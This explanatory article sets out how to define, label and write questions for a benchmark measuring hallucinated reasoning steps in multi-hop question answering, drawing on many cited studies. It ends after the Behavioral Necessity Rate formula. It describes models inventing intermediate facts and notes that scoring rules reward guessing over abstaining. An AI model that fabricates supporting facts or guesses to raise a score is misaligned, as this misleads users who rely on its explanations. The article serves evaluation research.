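# Building and validating a benchmark for hallucination in multi-hop reasoning

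## Hallucination, multi-hop questions and benchmarks

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Much of what they write is accurate, but the same process can produce a correct date or a wrong one in equally fluent prose, so readers can't tell from the wording which is correct. Researchers use the term hallucination for such errors, in which the model produces a specific claim (a name, a date, a court ruling, a software function) that has no support in the documents at hand or in the world. Definitions differ from paper to paper, and the choice of definition affects what a test measures.

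A multi-hop question cannot be answered with a single fact. The reader has to find one fact, use it to work out which fact to look for next, and repeat this until they reach the answer. Each step is a hop. Hallucination is hard to detect in multi-hop reasoning because one fact in the middle of the chain can be invented while the rest of the chain is sound.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the responses, used to compare models. Its test units are called items. In a multi-hop benchmark, an item consists of a question, any accompanying passages, a reference answer, and a gold chain, which is the intended sequence of hops to that answer.

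### An invented example

The question "In which year was the founder of the company that built the Corran Bridge born?" comes with three short passages. The reader learns from the first that Halden Works built the bridge, from the second that Mira Oste founded Halden Works, and from the third that Oste was born in 1871. The gold chain therefore has three hops, from bridge to company, from company to founder, and from founder to birth year. The bridge, company and founder are fictional.

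Here are four possible model responses, with the verdicts each would get from a check of its final answer and a check of its steps.

| Response | Steps the model writes | Final answer | Answer check | Step check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound chain | Halden Works built the bridge; Mira Oste founded Halden Works; Oste was born in 1871 | 1871 | Right | No hallucinated hop |
| Wrong founder, wrong year | Halden Works built the bridge; Jon Pell founded Halden Works; Pell was born in 1868 | 1868 | Wrong | Hallucinated |
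| Wrong founder, right year | Halden Works built the bridge; Jon Pell founded Halden Works; Pell was born in 1871 | 1871 | Right | Hallucinated |
| Abstention | The model writes that it cannot tell who founded the company | None | Not right | No hallucinated hop |

This sort of benchmark is built to catch responses like the one with the wrong founder and the right year. Jon Pell appears nowhere in the passages. The model invented him but still gave the correct birth year, 1871, perhaps because it is the only year in the passages and the model attached it to the wrong name. A scorer who looks only at the final answer would give this response full marks, even though anyone who relied on the explanation would believe in a founder who never existed.

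The answer check also makes a second error, which is easier to overlook, by treating the abstention the same as the response that invented Pell and got the year wrong. The abstention is unhelpful, since the passages contain the answer, but the model made nothing up. Many current scoring rules give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Accuracy on these four responses is 50%, and 50% contain a hallucinated hop, but the two percentages count different pairs of responses. Accuracy groups the sound chain with the lucky one. Reporting both percentages would not reveal this unless the scorer recorded both marks for each response.

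### Earlier multi-hop datasets

Multi-hop question datasets predate today's chatbots. HotpotQA (Yang et al., 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that draw on more than one Wikipedia article, and it marks the sentences that support each answer. 2WikiMultiHopQA (Ho et al., 2020) combines Wikipedia text with the structured database Wikidata and includes the path of facts leading to each answer. MuSiQue (Trivedi et al., 2022) joins single-hop questions into questions of two to four hops, partly because models could answer many of the older questions by shortcuts that skipped a hop.

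These datasets supply most of the working ideas for writing multi-hop items, but they were built before models commonly wrote out their reasoning at length. A model that does so has many more chances to hallucinate than one that returns only a name or a year.

### How much models still hallucinate

Hallucination has nearly disappeared on some older tests as models have improved, but it is still common on at least one newer test. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GPT-5 family gets down to a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long factual answers. On the paper's own benchmark, released in February 2026, GPT-5 hallucinated at a rate of 71.8%. Most of that gap must come from differences in the tests' topics, format and definition of failure, so a hallucination rate means very little without the name of the test.

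HalluHard starts from 950 seed questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model under test to cite a source for its factual claims. In the three domains outside programming, an automatic judge splits the responses into single claims, searches the web for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can, including PDFs. For each claim, it checks whether the cited source exists with the right details and whether the source supports what the model wrote. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails.

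Fan and colleagues tested 17 configurations of models. Some of the average rates were:

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | not tested |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | not tested |

Even in the best result, close to one claim in three was hallucinated. Web search lowered the hallucination rate a lot on average, but unevenly. For Claude Opus 4.5, it cut the rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%, but the rate on programming rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

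Search also changed the mix of errors. On research questions, it reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. In most of the remaining errors, the model cited a real source but made up what was in it. This is fairly close to the Corran Bridge failure, where a model is given the right passage but names the wrong founder.

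The 30% result matters, but it does not estimate how often a chatbot misleads an ordinary user. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported the best result as incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases. This is slightly inaccurate, because a true claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not support it. The average also mixes claims with whole responses, because in programming the judge marks the whole response as hallucinated if it contains a single invented function. The questions are also deliberately hard. For instance, half of the research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations.

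More reasoning did not reliably help either. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 went from 46.4% with no extended reasoning to 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's results barely changed across its three settings. Fan and colleagues point out that models which reason more tend to write longer, more detailed answers, and each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. The same concern applies to multi-hop questions, where the model has to write out intermediate facts.

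In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions to compare obscure but real things (little-known artworks, papers with fewer than 50 citations) with invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented things and hallucinated more on the real ones. The researchers guess that an obscure paper appears in the training data enough for a model to attempt an answer but too little for it to answer correctly. If so, a benchmark that uses only fictional entities and supplies no passages might make models seem less prone to hallucination than they are.

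HalluHard tests conversation over several turns, not multi-hop chains. Its items have no gold chain, and it doesn't check whether one claim leads properly to the next. Errors can carry forward in both settings; in HalluHard, hallucination rose in later turns in the domains with citations, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. But repeating a bad citation in a new answer is different from inventing a founder's name in order to get to a birth year. Fan and colleagues also exclude reasoning errors, such as 1+1=3, from their definition of hallucination, and in a multi-hop chain it is much harder to tell a false fact from a bad inference.

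### Testing models and testing detectors

The judge in HalluHard is a program that can make mistakes, so two postgraduate students checked it by labelling a little over 120 claims from ten responses, which took around ten hours. The students gave the same label 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported the content, and the judge matched their agreed labels 87.9% of the time. That is decent, but the sample is small and comes only from the research questions, so it provides little evidence of how well the judge handles court rulings.

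The phrase "hallucination benchmark" can refer to two kinds of benchmark. The first tests models on a fixed set of questions, and each new model writes new responses. The second tests detectors, which are programs that judge whether a response contains a hallucination. A detector benchmark must also fix the responses and a label for each one, and its score measures how well the detector recovers the labels. In the Corran Bridge example, a model being tested would have to give the birth year, while a detector would receive the finished response about Jon Pell and have to decide whether to flag it.

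For detector benchmarks there is now a fairly systematic list of requirements. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, set out seven properties and found that none of 23 existing benchmarks had them all:

- hallucinations that models produced naturally, without anyone planting them
- test labels that people have verified
- long source texts
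- training labels with realistic mistakes in them, since that is what developers of detectors usually have to work with
- both claims that contradict the source and claims that the source cannot confirm
- responses from several models
- questions from several domains

The Pell response contains both kinds of unsupported claim. The second passage contradicts the claim that Pell founded Halden Works, and no passage supports or contradicts the claim that he was born in 1871.

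The first property on the list matters most for multi-hop work. The evidence involves HaluEval, an earlier detector benchmark whose question-answering part came from HotpotQA and whose hallucinations came from a model prompted to produce them. Chen and colleagues found that a detector trained for the task had an F1 score, which penalises both missed hallucinations and false alarms, of 99.6% on HaluEval. The same approach scored only 66% to 69% on benchmarks with naturally occurring hallucinations, apparently because planted errors have recognisable features. The labels are also less reliable than they seem, because a model may ignore the instruction to hallucinate, and a response labelled clean may contain an unplanted error.

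The comparison is imperfect. HaluEval's question-answering passages average 344 characters, while the source texts in TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, average about 9,300. Half of HaluEval's samples are hallucinated, compared with 35% of those in TRIVIA+. Both differences probably make HaluEval easier. Still, the 30-point gap is large and is a good reason to collect invented hops from real model outputs instead of writing them by hand.

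A benchmark for models has that property automatically, since the models write the responses. It doesn't need noisy training labels. It still needs labels that people have verified, because a benchmark that scores thousands of reasoning chains will almost certainly rely on a judge model, which is a detector. The benchmark's developers will later use the chains that people labeled during its construction to test whether the judge can be trusted.

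### Two senses of "reliability"

The two papers use the word "reliability" for different things. Fan and colleagues apply it to models, and write that it "has not kept pace with capability". Chen and colleagues ask for reliable test labels. Using both senses in a project that evaluates both models and labels is likely to cause confusion, so it is safer to keep the word for labels. Labels are reliable to the extent that other annotators, working from the same written rules, would assign them again. How steady a model is over repeated runs can be called consistency.

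If a model answers the Corran Bridge question twenty times, naming Oste in fourteen runs and Pell in six, the split shows how consistent the model is. If two annotators read the same Pell response, and one marks the founder step as hallucinated while the other accepts it because the year is correct, their disagreement is a problem with label reliability, which running the model again will not fix. Consistent answers and reliable labels can still be wrong. The model could name Pell in all twenty runs, and annotators who misread the rules in the same way could agree on incorrect labels.

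### The order of work

Building the benchmark starts with a definition. Annotators cannot label "Jon Pell founded Halden Works" in the same way until someone has decided whether the passages or the outside world settle the matter, and what to do about the birth year that depends on it. The authors then write the items and check that each question really needs every hop. (The Corran Bridge item would need some repair at this point, since a model could guess 1871 simply because the passages contain no other year.)

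Next, people label the steps in real model outputs, and the benchmark's developers measure how far the labellers agree. Poor agreement often means that the definition was vague, in which case the developers have to start again from the beginning. This is annoying, but it takes less work than fixing the problem later. They score models only after this, because a score based on labels that nobody can reproduce has no clear meaning, and a judge model has to be checked against trustworthy human labels.

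Developers have to test for contamination, meaning whether models have already seen the items, their sources or their answers, before publication. Once the questions are public, they can end up in the next model's training data, and a right answer may then only show that the model has seen the question before. Release should therefore be the last step, after the developers have decided which items to keep private.

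## Defining the failure so that it can be labelled

Without a definition, one annotator may mark only the invented founder in the Pell response while another also marks the birth year, and both readings are reasonable. The definition has to settle such questions in enough detail that annotators can apply it to unforeseen responses.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can check a personality questionnaire against the personality itself. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model benchmarks, splitting a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and the claims based on the results. In the Corran Bridge example, the phenomenon is the invention of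 a link, and the task is a three-hop question with passages. The share of correct final answers would be a poor metric, because a high score would not be evidence that a model avoids inventing links.

Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers checked these by hand, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and coded each with a standard questionnaire.

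Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure. The review describes 47.8% of those definitions as contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. (Its appendix lists 225 contested definitions and 203 agreed ones, which would put the share slightly above half.) Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect.

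For a contested word like hallucination, Bean and colleagues' review recommends writing a precise definition, stating what it leaves out, and measuring any components separately. They also suggest a negative definition, which lists things that do not count. For example, repeating a memorised answer does not count as reasoning.

They also advise keeping unrelated skills out of the score. If the questions require world knowledge that the benchmark is not meant to test, its developers should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. For multi-hop hallucination, it is easier to put the needed facts in the passages, so that a model cannot fail just because it never learned them.

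### Support and truth

Much of the confusion about hallucination comes from two criteria that share the name. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote both of them out formally. Let $a$ be an answer, which an annotator can break into claims $c$, and let $R$ be the reference. Write $R \models c$ if the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ if it contradicts the claim. A value of 1 means that the answer is hallucinated:

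$$y_{\text{faith}}=1 \iff \text{for some claim } c \text{ in } a,\; R\not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}=1 \iff \text{for some claim } c \text{ in } a,\; R\models\neg c \;\text{ or }\; c \text{ is specific and false}$$

Under reference faithfulness, the annotator flags an answer if the reference does not support every claim in it. Under factual correctness, the annotator flags an answer only if a claim contradicts the reference or is both specific and false. A claim is specific if it gives a checkable detail, such as a name, date or number. Annotators check whether a claim is true against the reference first, then against outside sources if the reference does not settle it.

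The criteria differ on claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. The Corran Bridge example can't illustrate this, because no claim about Mira Oste is true or false beyond what the three passages contain. So the table instead adapts a real question from Valjakka and colleagues' labelling rules, "What is the capital of France?", with the reference answer "Paris".

| Answer | Type of answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
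|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Correct, nothing added | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | Correct, with a false detail | Flagged | Flagged |
| Lyon | Wrong | Flagged | Flagged |
| Paris, on the Seine | Correct, with a true detail that the reference lacks | Flagged | Not flagged |

An answer of "I am not sure" passes under both criteria, because it makes no claim about France.

An accurate reference never supports a false claim, so any answer that fails on correctness also fails on faithfulness. A correct answer can still fail on faithfulness if the reference doesn't support it. Someone who applies faithfulness when the benchmark is about correctness can therefore only overcount hallucinations. Judge models make this mistake too. If the reference wrongly gave Lyon as the capital of France, annotators would have to flag "Paris" under both formulas, since contradicting the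 reference is enough.

In Valjakka and colleagues' setting, $R$ is a short answer, but for multi-hop items with passages, $R$ has to be the passages. If $R$ were only "1871", even the sound chain would fail the faithfulness criterion, because "1871" does not support the claim that Halden Works built the bridge.

With that change, reference faithfulness is the better criterion for items with passages. Annotators have all the evidence in front of them, and the benchmark can use invented people and companies. However, this criterion penalizes a model for adding a true detail from memory, so the question should tell the model to use only the passages. Items without passages must be based on real facts and judged on factual correctness. A benchmark with both kinds of item should report two separate rates, because an average would not measure either criterion.

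### Answer, claim or hop

The definition must also specify whether annotators label the whole answer, each claim in it, or each hop.

Labelling a whole answer takes little effort, but it doesn't locate the error. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators marked 72.3% of answers to HotpotQA questions as hallucinated, compared with 30.3% for the trivia dataset TriviaQA, but these labels don't identify which link in the reasoning the models invented.

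Correct answers reached through a faulty step are fairly common. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a training method that rewards good intermediate steps. Even with this training, 26.8% of the model's 474 correct responses contained at least one flawed step. Not every flawed step is a hallucination, so this figure is not a hallucination rate.

*StepGap* (2026) reports a more dramatic result that is harder to trust. An automatic checker looked for steps without enough evidence in answers to 82 multi-hop questions. It flagged at least one step in 12 of the 13 correct answers (92%), but in only 56 of the 69 wrong answers (81%). Either nearly all the correct answers were lucky or the checker raises too many false alarms, and 13 correct answers are too few to tell which.

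The steps and the final answer are still related. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used a model with web search to check every fact in a large set of reasoning traces. Traces with an invented fact were substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. The questions were mostly single-hop, so the invented facts were usually background rather than links in a reasoning chain.

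Labelling each claim separately locates the error. In the Pell response, the passages support the claim about Halden Works but not the two about Pell. But a claim-level hallucination rate depends on how much the model writes. If a model added ten accurate remarks about the bridge, its rate would fall, although the reasoning chain would still contain the invented founder. Claim labels also give a made-up aside about the company's offices the same weight as a made-up founder.

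Labelling hops solves both problems, because the Corran Bridge chain has three hops however long the response is. But annotators then have to match free prose to the gold chain, and a model may reach the answer by a legitimate route that the gold chain doesn't include. An invented aside belongs to no hop in the gold chain, so a strict hop-by-hop label would miss it. The best compromise is probably to label hops and also record any unsupported fact elsewhere in the reasoning, marked as off the chain.

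### Failures that resemble hallucination

A hallucinated hop is part of a model's output. Missing knowledge and failed retrieval are possible causes, but they can also lead the model to abstain. The other failures in the table are mistakes a model can make without inventing anything.

| Failure | Example without a hallucinated hop | What would make it one |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | With no passages, the model writes that it does not know the founder | It names Jon Pell anyway |
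| Failed retrieval | The model writes that its search found nothing about the founder | It names a founder without a source |
| Invalid inference | "Oste was born in 1871, so she was born in the eighteenth century" | The conclusion is a new fact, such as the year she founded the company |
| Misread question | The model answers "Halden Works", as if the question were about the builder | It also gets the builder wrong |
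| Needless extra hop | After giving the birth year, the model adds that Oste turned 30 in 1901 | It adds a year of death that is not in the passages |

Retrieval complicates labelling mainly when the model does its own searching. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) separates two reasons for a missing passage: either no query could have returned it, or the model never sent a query that would have. An annotator can't tell these apart by reading the response, because both leave the same record. Supplying fixed passages avoids this problem.

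A passage is no help if it lacks the fact it is meant to provide. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports this defect in 27.3% of hops. Reranking the search results improved accuracy by 25.3% where the passage had been missing, but repeating the retrieval made almost no difference where the passage was present but lacked the fact. Such an item would be unfair in a benchmark that judges faithfulness to the supplied passages, because a model that knew the founder's name from elsewhere and gave it would be labelled as hallucinating when the fault was in the item.

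Invalid inference is the hardest of these to separate from hallucination, because a bad inference often ends in an unsupported claim. A workable test is whether a correct version of the same inference exists. The century can be worked out from a birth year of 1871, so answering "eighteenth" is an invalid inference. But nobody can work out from a birth year when a person founded a company, so a founding date is invented even if the model presents it as a conclusion. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) similarly separates errors in premises from errors in conclusions. It has a separate category for correct conclusions from false premises, which would include the Pell response with the right year.

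Needless hops are a fault of style or efficiency, and *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) puts irrelevant steps after the gold path in a separate category.

Annotators find it difficult to sort every failure into one of these types. For *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models under Matched Evidence* (2026), annotators sorted 300 failed answers into six types and reached only moderate agreement. Automatic rules for the same task matched the final human labels about 51% of the time. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) uses a similar scheme with five categories: hallucination, looking in the wrong place, missing the linking entity, faulty inference and bad formatting. A benchmark for one failure can avoid most of this difficulty by having annotators label each hop as hallucinated or not, and record the other types only as optional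 notes.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, separated the causes by designing items for each one, so that nobody had to infer the cause from the output. Their benchmark has 9,448 items in 65 tasks, and each item targets one of four sources of error:

- knowledge error, where the model has learned something wrong or out of date
- knowledge missing, where it never learned the fact
- reasoning error, where it has the facts but combines them badly
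- instruction-following error, where it breaks an explicit constraint such as a word limit

Items about recent news, private information and invented entities test for missing knowledge, and problems that contain everything needed to solve them test reasoning.

Wu and colleagues tested 24 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average error, 13.9%, with 13.8% for knowledge errors, 6.4% for missing knowledge, 19.7% for reasoning and 15.8% for instructions. Models that ranked well on knowledge errors tended to rank well on reasoning (a correlation of 0.68), but the correlation with instructions was much weaker (0.26).

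Separate scores also showed a trade-off that an average could have hidden. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on worked mathematics problems, its error rate in mathematics fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but its rate of knowledge errors rose from 43.2% to 67.0% and its rate for missing knowledge rose from 12.0% to 29.6%.

This is good evidence for measuring causes separately, but PRISM's "hallucination rate" is 100 minus the task score, so it includes arithmetic slips and responses that run over a word limit. Only 117 of the items belong to the triplet-based hopping task, which seems closest to a chain like the Corran Bridge one. PRISM's rates therefore can't be compared with a rate of hallucinated hops.

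### Errors carried forward

If a model hallucinates that Jon Pell founded Halden Works, its next step is likely to be about Pell too. The definition has to specify whether that step counts as a second hallucination.

One option is to stop labelling at the first error, which saves effort but loses a lot of information. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, point out that earlier work on reasoning errors did this, discarding every later step. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioProcessBench*, collected 3,872 reasoning traces about audio recordings, averaging about six steps each. First errors were concentrated around steps two and three, so stopping there would often leave half the trace or more unlabelled.

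Zhao and colleagues label a later step as wrong if it makes a new error, treats an earlier error as fact, or actively reinforces the faulty line of reasoning. They don't penalise a step that is valid in its immediate context just because an earlier one was wrong. This suits their aim of testing whether models can spot steps that nobody should believe.

Mukherjee and colleagues, working on mathematics, first link each step to the earlier steps that it depends on. They call a step a native error if it is wrong in itself, and an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but depends on at least one wrong step. In a benchmark with a gold chain, annotators can apply this distinction by replacing the inherited false element with the correct one and rereading the step. "Pell was born in 1871" becomes "Oste was born in 1871", which the third passage supports, so the step only inherited its error.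 "Pell was born in 1868" becomes "Oste was born in 1868", which is still wrong, so the model has introduced a new error.

| Rule | Wrong founder, right year | Wrong founder, wrong year |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | 1 error, last hop unlabelled | 1 error, last hop unlabelled |
| Count every step that treats an error as fact | 2 errors | 2 errors |
| Count new errors, mark inherited ones | 1 error, 1 inherited | 2 errors |

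Only the last rule distinguishes the two responses, and the benchmark should adopt it. Annotators should mark inherited errors separately and not count them again. Otherwise a model that invents one fact at the start of a four-hop chain would look several times worse than a model that invents one at the end. The drawback is that "Pell was born in 1871" is still a statement that the passages do not support, and a reader might believe it. Keeping the mark in the data lets other researchers count such steps if they want to.

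Counting inherited errors as hallucinations affects the share of hops that are hallucinated, but not the share of responses with at least one hallucinated hop, because a response with an inherited error also contains the false hop it came from. Hops that don't depend on an earlier hop cannot inherit errors, and *Omanic* (2026) leaves them out of its step-by-step error rates for chains.

### Borderline cases

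Suppose a model writes that Oste was born in the year the German Empire was proclaimed. The passage gives only the year 1871, so the statement is correct, but confirming it requires outside knowledge of when the Empire was proclaimed. Some annotators will accept the statement and others will flag it. A third label could cover such cases, but it needs a precise definition.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to define hallucination so that it could be labelled. Eleven annotators labelled 660 summaries, which ten models had written from 66 passages. To make the material hard, the researchers chose passages whose summaries automatic detectors had often disagreed about. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", annotators could choose "benign", for a clear hallucination that a reader would accept because common sense or world knowledge supports it, or "questionable",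 for a case that people might classify differently.

Annotators agreed less when the borderline labels were included. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.748 for the clear labels, 0.679 when "benign" was merged with "consistent", and 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a separate category. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues acknowledge the low agreement on borderline labels and write that they need a better taxonomy.

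The label "questionable" is a problem partly because it describes other people's opinions, so an annotator working alone has to guess how colleagues would label the text. How the borderline labels were counted also changed the results a great deal. Counting both of them along with "unwanted", rather than "unwanted" alone, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate from 49.2% to 83.6% and moved it from fourth place to a tie for seventh.

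Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, replaced these labels with stricter ones. A sentence is "Out-Dependent" if the document supports it only when combined with outside knowledge. It is "Ambiguous" if it has several readings that would get different labels. Annotators follow a decision tree and must cite a reliable web source whenever they choose "Out-Dependent".

The new rules caught cases that FaithBench's rules had missed. FaithBench's annotators had all accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage gave the year only as the prize's 46th. Ding and colleagues labelled the summary Out-Dependent.

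Of the 2,044 sentences, about 9% were Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous, so nearly all the borderline cases involved outside knowledge. How a benchmark counts borderline cases can affect a model's error rate more than the clear errors do. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful and another 16% were borderline, so its error rate could be 6% or 22%.

The figures come from summaries, and multi-hop chains may produce a different mix. They still support using one borderline label, for steps that need outside knowledge, rather than a general label for doubt. An annotator who is unsure for some other reason has probably found a gap in the labelling guide, and should write a note so that it can be fixed.

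### A model definition

A hop is hallucinated if it asserts a specific fact, such as a name, date, number, event or relationship, that the supplied passages contradict or do not support. For an item without passages, a hop is hallucinated if it asserts a specific fact that contradicts the reference or is false. Annotators label each hop separately, and they count a hallucinated hop even when the final answer is correct. They also count an invented fact in a step outside the gold chain, but mark it as off-chain. They do not count an abstention (even when the passages contain the answer), a vague statement, an invalid inference from supported facts, a misread question, or a needless step whose facts are supported. If correcting an earlier false fact would make a step supported, they mark the step as inherited and do not count it again. If a step is supported only by combining the passages with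 outside knowledge, they mark it as outside-dependent and cite a source. Results are reported with and without outside-dependent steps. A response counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one hallucinated hop.

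## Writing questions that need every hop

Annotators use the definition to decide what to mark in a model's written steps, but the questions determine whether the model needed those steps. If a model can get to 1871 without working out who founded Halden Works, its answer doesn't depend on the founder it names, and the item is weak evidence about what models do when they need a link.

### Joining single facts

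For HotpotQA, crowd workers read pairs of linked passages and wrote questions that seemed to need both but often didn't. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) instead built its questions by joining existing single-hop questions, and most later benchmark builders have copied some part of this method.

The same method produces the Corran Bridge question. The writer starts with three single-hop questions, each with one short answer and a passage that states it: who built the Corran Bridge (Halden Works), who founded Halden Works (Mira Oste), and in which year Mira Oste was born (1871). The writer can join two questions when the answer to one is a named entity that appears in the other. "Mira Oste" answers the founder question and appears in the birth question, so those two can be joined. The writer then replaces each intermediate answer with a description.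 "Mira Oste" becomes "the founder of Halden Works", and "Halden Works" becomes "the company that built the Corran Bridge", so the finished question contains neither name.

A shared name doesn't guarantee that one question depends on the other. Trivedi and colleagues tested for dependence by masking the shared name in the later question and running a trained model on it. If the model still produced the right answer, they discarded the pair. The Corran Bridge item would fail this test because 1871 is the only year in its passages.

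After filtering, Trivedi and colleagues added distractor passages, which resemble the relevant ones but lack the needed facts, and had crowd workers turn the joined questions into readable English, producing about 25,000 questions. A model limited to single-hop reasoning scored about 30 points lower on them than on earlier datasets. This was good evidence at the time that the filters had removed many shortcuts, though it has held up less well with current models.

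*ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) automates the joining with relational databases, where a key in one table points to a record in another. A film table gives a film's director and a director table gives the year of birth, so a program can combine them to generate the question "Was the director of the 2001 film *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* born in the 1950s?" The hidden value is Chris Columbus, and the program searches the model's explanation for his name. *ERBench* defines a right answer with a wrong rationale as a hallucination, as in the Pell case, but its "hallucination rate" counts only wrong answers. On one set of single-hop questions about books, GPT-3.5 got 77% of the answers right but gave a right answer with the right rationale only 12% of the time, and its hallucination rate was 5%.

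Yes-or-no questions are also a poor format because their answers are much easier to guess than a year or a name. In the same tests, Llama 2 got 2% of the football questions right in their basic wording and 100% in the negated wording, so it was presumably giving nearly the same answer every time.

### One right answer at every hop

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, examined a sample of 80 MuSiQue questions and discarded seven because the question or its reference answer was defective. One asked which team the 2017 BBC African Footballer of the Year plays for. The reference answer was Egypt, but the models named his club. Another asked which county borders Bancroft's county, although several do. For "Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father?", all nine models answered Mahmoud Mirza, which is arguably correct but doesn't match the reference answer.

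Seven in 80 is nearly 9%, and the true share may be higher, because the researchers hand-checked only the questions that at most two of the nine models answered correctly. This problem is likely to grow when builders discard easy questions, since a wrong reference answer always makes a question look hard.

In a hallucination benchmark, the intermediate answers have to be unique too. If the passages credited Halden Works to Oste and a partner, a model could name the partner and give a different year without inventing anything. Annotators working from the gold chain might still mark the answer as a hallucination.

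### Number, shape and wording

MuSiQue's questions come in six shapes. Two hops can only form a chain. Three hops can form a chain, or the third can depend on two independent facts. For example, to answer "Where did the founder of Halden Works meet the architect of the Corran Bridge?", the reader has to identify both people before finding where they met. Four hops allow three arrangements.

The mix of question lengths matters because each additional hop gives a model another chance to fail. If a model had a 10% chance of hallucinating at each hop, independently, then 19% of its two-hop responses and 34% of its four-hop responses would contain a hallucinated hop. Two benchmarks could report different rates for the same model just because one has more long questions. The simplest remedy is to write similar numbers of questions at each length and report results for each length separately. The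 assumption of a constant rate per hop is probably too optimistic. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* that accuracy on symbolic tasks dropped sharply with length, and that most of the errors fell into a few types.

The Corran Bridge question also states the route to its answer, from bridge to company to founder. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) calls this "path-hinting" and objects that it tests whether a model can follow a route rather than find one. The paper's benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions that leave the route out. One asks for the father of Kane Cornes. The model searches a copy of Wikipedia that hides the more direct routes, so it has to go through his brother, the brother's stepmother and the stepmother's husband.

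That is a reasonable test of search, but explicit wording is better for labelling hops because an open question has many more legitimate routes outside the gold chain. The Cornes route also depends on the two brothers having the same father, a fact missing from all three of its links. Annotators of a hallucination benchmark would argue about gaps like this.

### Ways around the chain

Tao and colleagues describe three ways a model can bypass a gold chain. It may recall the answer from its training. It may find a shorter path that nobody annotated, for example if a distractor passage mentions "the bridge builder Mira Oste, born in 1871". Or it may use a surface cue, for example if the question asks for a year and the passages contain only one.

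A closed-book run, in which the model gets the question without its passages, catches the most obvious cases of recall but misses many others. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *ChainCheck* that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered only 3.5% of their MuSiQue test questions closed-book. Yet when Tao and colleagues removed one supporting passage at a time, other models still recovered most of the answers. Those models may have been stronger. Another likely reason is that a model that cannot answer a whole question from memory can often remember the one fact missing after a single deletion.

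*Demystifying deep search* uses a stricter screen that other builders could easily copy. A question passes only if a strong model fails it with no evidence, answers it correctly with the full chain, and fails it whenever any one hop is missing. People then review the questions that pass. Because a single model does all the checking, another model may still be able to answer without using every hop.

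### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

Tao and colleagues turned the deletion test into a score, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). They give the model all the passages and keep only the items it answers correctly. For each of these, they remove the evidence for one hop at a time, run the model again, and note the share of removals that make it fail. BNR is the average of these shares:

$$\text{BNR}=\frac{1}{|I^+|}\sum_{i\in I^+}\frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h\in H_i}(1-D_{ih})$$

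Here $I^+$ is the set of items that the model answers correctly with all the evidence, $H_i$ is the set of hops in item $i$, and $D_{ih}$ is 1 if the model still answers correctly without hop $h$ and 0 otherwise.

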